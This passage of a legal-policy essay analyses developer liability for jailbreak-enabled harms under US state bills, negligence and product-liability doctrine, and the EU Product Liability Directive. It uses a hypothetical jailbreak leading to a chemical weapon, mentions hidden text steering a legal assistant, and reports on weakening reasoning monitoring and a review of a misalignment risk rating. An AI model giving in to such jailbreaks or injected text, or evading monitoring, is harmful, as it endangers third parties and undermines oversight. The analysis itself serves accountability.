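A developer would lose the immunity through recklessness or wilful misconduct, or if it updated its documents late and the delay caused the harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that hidden text in a contract can make its legal assistant misreport a clause. It has until 31 March to update its documents. If it misses that deadline, and on 10 April a lawyer who would have heeded the warning gives a client bad advice, the developer would lose its immunity for that harm.

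This rule rewards developers for disclosing known failures, but the 30 days begin only when the developer discovers one, so a developer that tests little will have fewer failures to disclose than one that red-teams heavily. The requirement to match competitors' model cards partly offsets this, because a card that describes almost no evaluation would compare badly with theirs.

Lummis argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in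 January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

### Illinois SB 3444: protection against catastrophe claims

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered the broadest protection of these bills, and it covered the worst harms. It would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harm much as New York's June 2025 bill had, with the same threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

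To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its assessments. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing procedures and safeguards. No regulator would have checked the protocol, so a court would have been the first to examine it, after a catastrophe.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Signing the EU's code of practice could therefore have contributed to immunity in Illinois from claims over a hundred deaths, although it doesn't create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

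Senator Bill Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, presented it at an April 2026 hearing. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described it as an initiative of OpenAI. OpenAI said that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, so the bill set the bar "very low".

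In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection. It said it had not addressed that provision when it testified for the bill, and that some people had taken its silence as an endorsement, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. That explanation is hard to accept because the protocol and the report were conditions for the protection, and without it the bill would have required developers to do almost nothing.

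SB 3444 never left the Senate, where it went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the audit law, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed.

The table compares the defences, using the May 2025 version of SB 813.

| Law or bill | What the company must do | Who checks | Whose claims it blocks | What defeats it |
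|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (repealed) | Find and cure the violation, and follow a recognised framework | Attorney General, then a court | Attorney General's | No cure, or no framework |
| Texas HB 149 | Discover the violation, for example by red-teaming | Attorney General, then a court | Attorney General's | Discovery by a route not on the list |
| Ohio Data Protection Act | Keep a cybersecurity programme that fits a recognised framework | A court | Tort claims over data breaches | A programme that falls short of the framework |
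| California SB 813 (May 2025) | Have the model certified | A private body, designated by the Attorney General | Injury and property claims, unless rebutted | Proof of carelessness, or no certificate at the time of injury |
| RISE Act | Publish a model card, a specification and known limitations | A court | Claims over errors in professional use | Recklessness, or a missing update that causes the harm |
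| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | A court | Claims over critical harms | Intent, recklessness, or breaking the protocol before release |

### The jailbreak example in Texas and Illinois

Suppose the user in the jailbreak example lives in Texas and uses the third jailbreak to make a chemical weapon. The developer spent three weeks looking for jailbreaks and repaired the two that its testers found, so the Attorney General would struggle to show that the developer intentionally aimed to encourage violence. HB 149 also protects a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. The red-teaming defence does not apply, because the two jailbreaks the testers found were weaknesses, not violations of the Texas law. The victims could still sue the developer.

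Colorado's laws don't apply to the example, because the repealed Act covered discrimination and its replacement covers automated decisions about consumers. Ohio's defence would matter only if the user had jailbroken a company's chatbot to extract personal data and the people affected had then sued the company over its security.

Under SB 3444, a developer's liability would have depended on the number of victims. If the weapon had seriously injured 99 people, the harm would not have met the definition, and a careless developer could have owed damages to all of them. If it had injured 100, the same developer might have owed nothing, even though its testing was no different. A legislature that wanted to protect developers from claims large enough to bankrupt them could cap damages instead, which wouldn't leave the victims of a larger disaster worse off than those of a smaller one.

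The developer would still have had to show that it followed its protocol before release. If the protocol promised that outsiders would attack each repair and none did, the developer would have lost the protection. After release, it would have lost the protection only by acting intentionally or recklessly, and recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If staff confirmed that the third jailbreak worked and left it open for six weeks, the victims could argue that the developer was reckless. That argument would be much harder to make if nobody at the company monitored the forum where the stranger published it, so the bill would have given the less attentive developer the better defence.

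## What meeting or breaching these duties does in a damages claim today

An injured person can still sue a developer after a jailbreak, and none of the testing defences that Colorado, Texas and Congress have considered currently prevents it. The claim falls under ordinary law. In the United States, this is mostly state negligence and product liability law, where breaking a safety statute can establish fault but obeying one rarely wins the case for the developer. In the EU, it is national law, including strict liability rules for defective products released from 9 December 2026. Liability under those rules depends on how safe the product was, so the developer's care counts for less.

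### Breaking a safety statute can establish fault

American courts call the doctrine negligence per se, and a strong majority of states follow it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of US law. Under its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident that followed and to protect people like the victim.

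In California the breach raises a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by justifying or excusing it. A model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), lists four conditions:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation
- the violation caused death, injury or damage to property
- the harm came from the kind of event that the law aimed to prevent
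- the victim belonged to the group that the law aimed to protect

The jury normally decides the first two and the judge the last two.

Suppose a developer promised in its SB 53 framework that outsiders would attack every repair, and none did. The violation would be easy to prove, but the third condition would be harder to meet because SB 53 is about catastrophes. If a jailbreak led to an attack that injured 12 people, well below the law's threshold, the developer would argue that the legislature wasn't trying to prevent that event. The victims could reply that the same safeguards stop large and small attacks alike, but the doctrine covers only the harms the law was meant to prevent.

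A judge might also hesitate because the developer wrote the rule it broke. The instruction quotes a decision explaining that courts borrow a statutory standard when a legislature has "generalized a standard from the experience of the community". SB 53 contains no such standard for testing. Treating each framework as the legal measure of care would also give developers more reason to promise little. The claimant's best answer is that the legislature itself ordered developers to keep their promises, so breaking one breaches the statute, whoever chose the details. A judge could accept either argument, but seems more likely to let the jury consider the broken promise as evidence than to treat it as decisive.

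The *Restatement* also lists excuses, including one for a person who took reasonable care in trying to comply and one for cases where a statute presents its requirements to the public confusingly. The second wouldn't help a developer that misread its own ambiguous framework, since the developer caused the confusion.

### Obeying a statute is only evidence of care

Compliance has a weaker effect than breach. The California instruction quotes an appeal court's statement that compliance "does not prove the absence of negligence", and the American Law Institute took the same position in its second and third Restatements. A jury may treat compliance as a sign of care and still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Legislators usually set minimum precautions and can't foresee every situation in which those won't be enough.

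Following industry practice doesn't guarantee safety from liability either. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), a federal appeal about two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Two of the barges sank in a gale. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds, but neither tug received it because their radios, which were the masters' private sets, didn't work. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what nearly everyone did.

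Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that prudent conduct is usually common conduct, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and could warn a crew of dangers they had no other way to learn about. A statute on ships' radios required a transmitter for calling for help, so Hand found that it had no bearing on whether a tug needed a receiver.

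A developer can't defend weak safeguards merely by showing that its competitors' safeguards are equally weak. Its position is worse if some competitors do better. For example, a claimant against one of the two developers whose models failed FAR.AI's tests would argue that the developer should have adopted the defences others already used, just as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* should have fitted radios.

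The comparison with the radio is limited because a filter that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it, while nobody doubted that a working radio would receive the forecast. A filter can also block legitimate users, such as biologists. A claimant would need to identify a particular precaution and show that its burden was reasonable and that it would probably have prevented the harm.

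Product defect claims follow nearly the same pattern. Under the American Law Institute's separate Restatement on product liability, a design or warning that breaches a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute covers, while compliance is again only evidence.

### How laws without a private right to sue still matter

The California, New York and Illinois laws leave fines to the state Attorney General, but private claimants can still rely on these laws in a negligence lawsuit. According to a decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California, negligence per se is an evidentiary presumption within an ordinary negligence claim, not a separate ground for suing. The claimant sues for negligence and uses the statute to show what reasonable care required. A legislature can try to prevent this use, as Texas seems to have done in its AI law.

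Even where a court rejects the presumption, these laws produce useful evidence. Published frameworks and release reports show which precautions developers consider feasible. From 2028, Illinois audits will record material deviations from a framework. The EU Code of Practice has no force in an American court, but it could help an expert witness explain what competent testing involves. If most large developers let outsiders test a version of the model without filters and the defendant didn't, a jury could infer that the defendant was careless.

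A company's broken promise is especially damaging evidence against it, because the promise shows that the company once thought the precaution worth taking. Many American courts admit a company's internal rules as evidence but refuse to treat them as the legal standard, partly to avoid punishing companies for aiming higher than the law requires. That seems the right approach to safety frameworks too. Under it, a developer with a precise framework is still at some disadvantage, but a careful developer can show the jury dated logs of what it did.

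A false statement about testing could support a misrepresentation claim, but only by someone who relied on it. A hospital that bought a model after reading about its safeguards might qualify, but a passer-by injured by a weapon almost certainly wouldn't.

### When federal approval bars a claim

Valid federal law displaces, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, including the negligence and product liability rules that courts developed. In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) groups pre-emption with negligence per se and the compliance defence as the doctrines that govern how statutes affect tort claims, and notes that many scholars consider the three a muddle. Two Supreme Court cases about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show what determines whether pre-emption applies.

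In the first, *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), a Medtronic balloon catheter ruptured in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure, after his doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved that specific device after a type of review that averaged 1,200 hours per application, and Medtronic couldn't make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The US Supreme Court held that negligence and strict liability claims impose such requirements, so the Riegels' claims failed.

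The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012) explains that the protection covers state claims only to the extent that they differ from or add to the federal requirements. The protection also depends on the device having gone through the full approval process. Most new devices of this class reach the market through a quicker review, which checks only that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and the Court had earlier held that this review did not bar the claims. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices by the quicker route and approved 32 by the full one.

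The second case concerned Diana Levine, a professional musician who lost her forearm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld her award even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Congress had also never passed a clause for drugs like the one for devices. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in drug labeling case* (2009) reports that the majority called this silence "powerful evidence" that Congress didn't intend FDA oversight to be exclusive. The trial judge had told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that compliance didn't prove the warnings adequate.

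A published safety framework is much closer to Wyeth's label than to Medtronic's catheter. The developer writes it and can strengthen it at any time. It gives the developer less protection from claims than the label gave Wyeth, because no agency approves it. A state law also can't pre-empt the same state's negligence law, so a legislature that wanted to block claims would have to limit them itself, as the failed Illinois bill SB 3444 would have done.

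*Riegel* matters more for a future federal law. If Congress barred states from imposing further "requirements" on frontier developers, a court could read that word to cover damages claims even if the law never mentioned them.

### Lawsuits that allege poor testing or safeguards

Most of the current lawsuits concern people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed in conversation. A mother sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her suit to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

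*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is more directly about testing. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release a model sooner. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing among other things that their son had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. That defence raises the same issue as the jailbreak example, except that the person who bypassed the safeguards was also the victim. If a user can defeat a safeguard by claiming to be writing fiction, the developer will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

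More suits followed in 2026. In June, another parent sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT hadn't done enough to prevent a child's suicide (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a San Francisco suit that a chatbot deepened his delusions because it lacked safeguards (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, also in San Francisco, alleging negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

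The suit closest to the jailbreak example involves a user who allegedly wanted to harm someone else. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the allegation that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. A court in such a case has to consider what a developer owes to people who never used its product.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege under consumer protection law that the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. California filed its own suit over OpenAI's testing in November.

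The October and November cases are at an early stage, and the complaints contain only allegations. Even if the claimants win, most of these cases will do little to establish how well a model must resist a determined attacker, because they concern what a chatbot said to vulnerable people in ordinary use. They are more likely to settle whether a model counts as a product and whether hurried testing can be negligent, and both answers would also apply to a jailbreak claim.

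### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The FTC demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

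OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

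The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its request for marketing materials alongside safety records suggests it may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. SB 53's ban on false statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk, but the FTC could also pursue a company that exaggerates how well its model resists ordinary fraud.

Injured people can't sue under the FTC's statute, and the inquiry won't decide their claims. It could still help them if the agency publishes a complaint or order describing what a company's staff knew.

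### The EU's new law on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products. A person harmed by a model released in November 2026 would probably have to claim under the old rules, unless a later modification was substantial enough to make it a new product.

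The Directive expressly counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) confirms that this includes AI systems and software supplied as a service, so a model is covered even if customers can reach it only through the developer's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, so a company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers would probably still be liable.

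Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. In the CV example, the applicants whom the hidden text pushed down the ranking have lost a chance of a job, which isn't one of these kinds of damage.

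A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by pointing to a competitor's more robust model. But that model could still help show what level of safety people are entitled to expect.

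Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. An injured person could therefore obtain test records that the AI Office must keep confidential. The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds such evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

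Compliance with the law is a defence only if the defect is *due to* compliance, for example because a statute required a dangerous design. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to leave a model open to jailbreaks, so this defence is almost useless to developers whose models are jailbroken. Since the Act permits some residual risk, a developer can comply with it and still be liable for harm its system causes.

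A developer also has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The EU's Court of Justice has long measured this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer can't rely on its own staff's ignorance. For a product that stays under the manufacturer's control after release, the Directive also refers to knowledge during the period of control. A developer that hosts its model and can update it at any time should therefore have to keep up with jailbreaks published after release, although the wording leaves some room for argument. A member state may remove this defence entirely if its law already did so, and otherwise only for specific kinds of product.

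Whether the defence succeeds for a jailbreak depends largely on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the model's vulnerability to a particular technique, the defence may succeed when the technique is new, because the vulnerability may have been undiscoverable. The defence fails if the defect is the model's general weakness against skilled attackers, since every developer already knows about that. But the general description may also make it harder for the claimant to prove a defect, because people may not be entitled to expect complete resistance from a kind of product widely known to lack it.

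Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. They can't use that defence when the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that leaves a published jailbreak unfixed for weeks therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the model was safe when it went on sale.

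If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the developer is still liable to the victim in full. The Directive's recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, which would matter if a user jailbroke a model and hurt himself. Terms of use can't exclude liability to an injured person.

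National law still governs claims based on a developer's fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped these claimants by presuming that certain breaches of duty had caused the harmful output and by giving them a right to evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants therefore rely on national rules, such as a German one that resembles negligence per se. Under that rule, a person who culpably breaches a statute that protects others must compensate them.

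### Are Articles 15 and 55 "mandatory product safety requirements"?

The presumption of defect after a breach depends on this phrase, which the Directive doesn't define. No court has yet had to apply it to the AI Act.

Article 15 fits it well. A high-risk system can't lawfully go on sale without meeting the article's requirements, which concern the system's own properties, and it must carry the CE mark that shows conformity with EU product rules. Genorma, a seller of technical standards, links the Directive to the same family of CE-marking laws in *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive*. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces recitals on the reform, includes consistency with product safety legislation among the stated aims.

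The main objection is that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which product safety law traditionally doesn't. That shouldn't exclude Article 15 as a whole, because the Directive already limits the presumption to rules intended to prevent the damage in question. If someone manipulates a diagnostic system and a patient receives the wrong treatment, the article's security requirements are clearly meant to prevent that injury. The more immediate obstacle is that Article 15 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can show a breach of it before then.

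It is less clear whether Article 55 should be included. Its duties are binding and protect health and safety, among other things, which favours including it. But the Directive's test is whether *the product* fails to comply, while much of Article 55 regulates what the developer does. A developer's failure to document a test, for example, doesn't make the model less safe. Article 55 also targets systemic risks, so a developer could argue that it doesn't aim to protect any particular victim.

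It is probably best to treat the article's duties separately. The duties to mitigate systemic risks and provide adequate cybersecurity affect how safe the model is, so a court could reasonably treat them as product safety requirements. The duties to document tests and report incidents are not requirements of that kind. Adversarial testing falls in between, because it is meant to make the model safer but a model can be safe without it. The argument about particular victims is weak when the harm is the kind that made the risk systemic, such as injuries from a chemical weapon.

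The Code of Practice is voluntary, so failing to follow it can't trigger the presumption by itself but may help to prove a breach of Article 55.

### The jailbreak example in an American court

Suppose the user makes a chemical weapon that injures 12 people, who sue the developer in California. The developer kept every promise in its framework.

The victims get no presumption of negligence and have to prove it in the ordinary way. Compliance helps the developer, but the jury can still ask whether a reasonable company would have done more given how dangerous the information was. The developer would also argue that the user's crime was the real cause, but this argument is weak because the safeguards existed to prevent that kind of crime. In *Wyeth*, the jury similarly refused to let the clinician's mistakes excuse the manufacturer.

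If the third jailbreak used a new technique and the developer blocked it within a day, the victims would probably lose. If staff left it unblocked for six weeks, the victims would have a good case, even though the framework contained no commitment on response times.

Now suppose the framework promised that outsiders would attack each repair, and the developer skipped this test. With only 12 people injured, the victims would struggle to establish negligence per se, but the broken promise would still be strong evidence of carelessness. They would also have to prove causation. If the third jailbreak was a slight variant of the second, the skipped test would very likely have found it, and the victims should win. If it had nothing to do with either repair, the test would probably have missed it, and the developer could win despite having broken the law.

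Shortened tests are harder to connect to an injury. Suppose the developer promised 20 days of outside testing but gave 15, in which the testers found two jailbreaks. If they kept finding jailbreaks at random at the same average rate, they would have had about a 49% chance (1 − e^(−2/3)) of finding at least one more in the other five days. Their chance of finding the one the user later relied on would be even lower. Claimants generally have to show that the breach more likely than not made a difference, so these victims would need better evidence, perhaps from a tester who was already pursuing a similar attack when time ran out.

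### The jailbreak example in an EU court

Suppose the same developer released the model in the EU in January 2027, so the new Directive applies, and the attack in May injured 12 people there. Even if the developer met its duties, the victims can still win, because they don't have to prove fault. They have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The developer could also argue that weapon instructions are only information. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip wasn't a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the paper. The victims should reply that their complaint is about the software, whose safeguards failed to withhold the instructions. That reply seems stronger, but a court would have to decide how far the newspaper case extends.

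If the jailbreak was new and the attack came within hours of its publication, the compliant developer can reasonably argue that nobody could have discovered the technique and that people can't expect a model to resist every attack. After six weeks without a repair, both arguments are much weaker, and the victims would probably win. The developer would then owe full compensation even though the user committed the crime.

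The developer that skipped a promised test is in a worse position, mostly because the omission can help show that the model was defective. If the court accepts that the developer breached its Article 55 duty to mitigate the risk, it can presume a defect. Breaking a promise made only under the Code doesn't allow that presumption. Either way, the victims don't need to prove that the missing test would have found the third jailbreak, a requirement that might have defeated their claim in California. Liability under the Directive depends on whether the defect caused the injury, and if the defect is a safeguard that failed against a published prompt, the link to the weapon is fairly direct.

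A developer that never ran the test has no results to disclose. The presumption against defendants who withhold evidence covers only evidence they have, so it would apply to a developer that tested its model and hid a bad result, but not to one that avoided testing. People harmed by the untested model could still use the missing test to argue that the model was probably defective, and ask the court to presume what they can't prove because the technical proof is too difficult.

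## Should a developer that met its testing duties be shielded from blame?

In the United States and the EU, a developer can meet every testing duty and still have to pay for the harm that follows a jailbreak. Some scholars and legislators would change this with a compliance shield, or safe harbour, a rule that removes or reduces a developer's liability if it has met a statutory duty.

A company can deserve moral blame without being legally liable, as when it runs the required tests in bad faith but a statute protects it from claims. It may also owe victims money after doing everything anyone could reasonably ask, because strict liability doesn't require wrongdoing. Whether the law should shield a developer from liability depends mostly on who should bear the loss and how developers would respond to the shield, while blame depends on what the developer knew and could have done.

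### The case for a legal shield

Nobody can build a model that resists every attack, so holding developers liable for every successful one seems unfair, especially when a criminal caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which examines liability for crimes involving AI agents, predicts that developers will argue that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the injury. It argues that this defence should succeed only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could keep weak safeguards and then use their failure as a defence.

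That limit is sensible but hard to apply. In the jailbreak example, the user needed no skill to paste in a technique that a stranger had published, but finding it may have taken an expert weeks. It would be better to ask whether competent testing, or a quick response after publication, would have stopped the attack. That question focuses on the developer's conduct, which is what the fairness argument is about.

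Fairness to victims is a reason not to shield the developer. If a shield blocks their claim, the 12 people injured by the chemical weapon bear the loss themselves unless the criminal can compensate them. They had no say in the model's release and earned nothing from it, whereas the developer chose to take the risk and can insure itself or raise its prices. A legislature could reduce this unfairness by pairing a shield with a compensation fund. The US Congress did this for vaccines in 1986, when it sent most injury claims to a fund financed by a tax on each dose.

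Predictability is a second reason for a shield. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that competing private bodies regulate AI developers and that participating developers get a safe harbour from tort claims over misuse by their users. He thinks regulators should develop quantitative, objective standards instead of adding paperwork that doesn't define responsible use of AI. A developer that knows the standard can plan and buy insurance more easily than one that has to guess what a jury will think in five years.

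But there is no agreed quantitative standard for resistance to jailbreaks, and any standard will lag behind the attacks and be readable by attackers. Ball himself warns that regulators in complex technical fields struggle to avoid deferring to the companies they regulate. He expects competing private bodies to handle this better, though imperfectly. They might, but they can also compete by being lenient, since they depend on developers choosing them.

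Ball also thinks developers should bear some of the costs of misuse. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day and says it would be unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and taxpayers. His scheme therefore relies on the private bodies' rules in place of damages claims.

Developers also write much of the standard themselves. Martino Lena gives two examples from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its dangerous capabilities, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI also reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena considers such choices defensible, and they may well be, but a shield would give legal force to the protected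 company's judgements about itself.

The hindsight argument for a shield is harder to dismiss. Once a jailbreak has caused a disaster, the missing precaution looks obvious. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge whether a city should take a precaution against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those told that the flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking it. A procedure meant to correct the bias made no significant difference.

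A careful developer therefore has reason to fear a jury even if the judge tells jurors to ignore hindsight. This supports giving compliance some extra weight, but not granting immunity, which would also protect a developer that ignored a danger that was obvious at the time.

### What an extra million dollars of testing is worth

Supporters also argue that a shield rewards testing. It does, but only up to the legal minimum.

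Suppose a developer has completed every required test. It could spend another $1 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $400 million harm from 2% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $8 million to $4 million, so society would gain $4 million for a cost of $1 million. Whether the developer gains depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | Expected damages without extra testing | Expected damages with it | Developer's gain after paying $1 million |
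|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield | $0 | $0 | −$1 million |
| Strict liability | $8 million | $4 million | +$3 million |
| Negligence, if victims always prove a preventable harm | $4 million | $0 | +$3 million |
| Negligence, if they prove it 20% of the time | $0.8 million | $0 | −$0.2 million |

Under the full shield, the developer loses money by making its model safer. It might do so anyway to protect its reputation, but damages give it no reason to.

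A developer is liable for negligence only if a court considers its omission careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions a much-debated definition under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Here the testing costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million in expected harm, so by this definition a developer that skipped it would be negligent. The developer would then owe damages only for the half of the harms that the testing would have prevented.

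Claimants normally have to show that the testing would more likely than not have made a difference. Victims who had only these statistics would show a probability of exactly 50% and lose, so they would need evidence about the particular jailbreak. In this example, the extra testing pays for itself only if victims of preventable harms can prove their case more than a quarter of the time.

A defender of shields could reply that the legislature should make the extra testing a condition of protection. A developer that otherwise faced strict liability would then spend $1 million to avoid $8 million in expected damages, a gain of $7 million, which is a stronger incentive than strict liability alone provides.

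The reply is correct for tests that the legislature or regulator required, but a shield removes the incentive to run any others. A shield is therefore attractive if rule-makers know which tests are worth running, but dangerous if developers know better. Developers usually learn first which jailbreak tests are worth running, because they see their own unreleased models and the attacks on their own servers.

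Strict liability has a weakness too, because a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. If the developer had only $50 million and no insurance, the extra testing would save it just $500,000 in expected damages, so it would not spend $1 million on that testing. The large developers covered by the state laws could probably pay for a $400 million harm, but no company could fully compensate the victims of a pandemic, so legislators need testing duties for the worst harms whatever liability rule they choose.

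### When finding a flaw creates evidence

Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for flaws. Suppose that without the extra testing, victims would have a 10% chance of proving negligence, because nobody could show what the developer should have known. With a 2% chance of harm, the developer's expected damages would be 2% × 10% × $400 million, or $800,000. The extra testing halves the chance of harm but produces a written record of a weakness that the developer can't fully repair. If that record raises the victims' chance of winning to 50%, expected damages rise to 1% × 50% × $400 million, or $2 million. The developer is then worse off for having made the model safer, even before it pays for the testing.

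The problem is smaller for developers that fix what they find, because their records show that they took care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a study of managing frontier AI risks, argues that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is probably true when a weakness is easy to fix. It is less reassuring for a company that finds a serious weakness a week before release and would have to delay the launch to fix it.

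One solution is to keep test findings out of court. American courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Extending that rule to everything a tester writes would go too far, because victims could then never use a tester's memo showing that managers knew about a universal jailbreak and released the model anyway.

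It is better to increase the liability of developers that don't test. Testing duties already do some of this, since a developer with no test records has probably breached them. Courts could do the rest by treating a failure to look for flaws as seriously as a failure to fix them. In the example, if victims also had a 50% chance of winning when the developer had skipped the extra testing, its expected damages would be $4 million without that testing and $2 million with it.

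### Does formal compliance make a model safe?

Shielding a developer from blame because it has the right documents means assuming that its model is probably reasonably safe. There is little evidence on whether this is true, and much of it comes from Anthropic, partly because Anthropic has let outsiders examine more than most companies have.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training.

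Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. They also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

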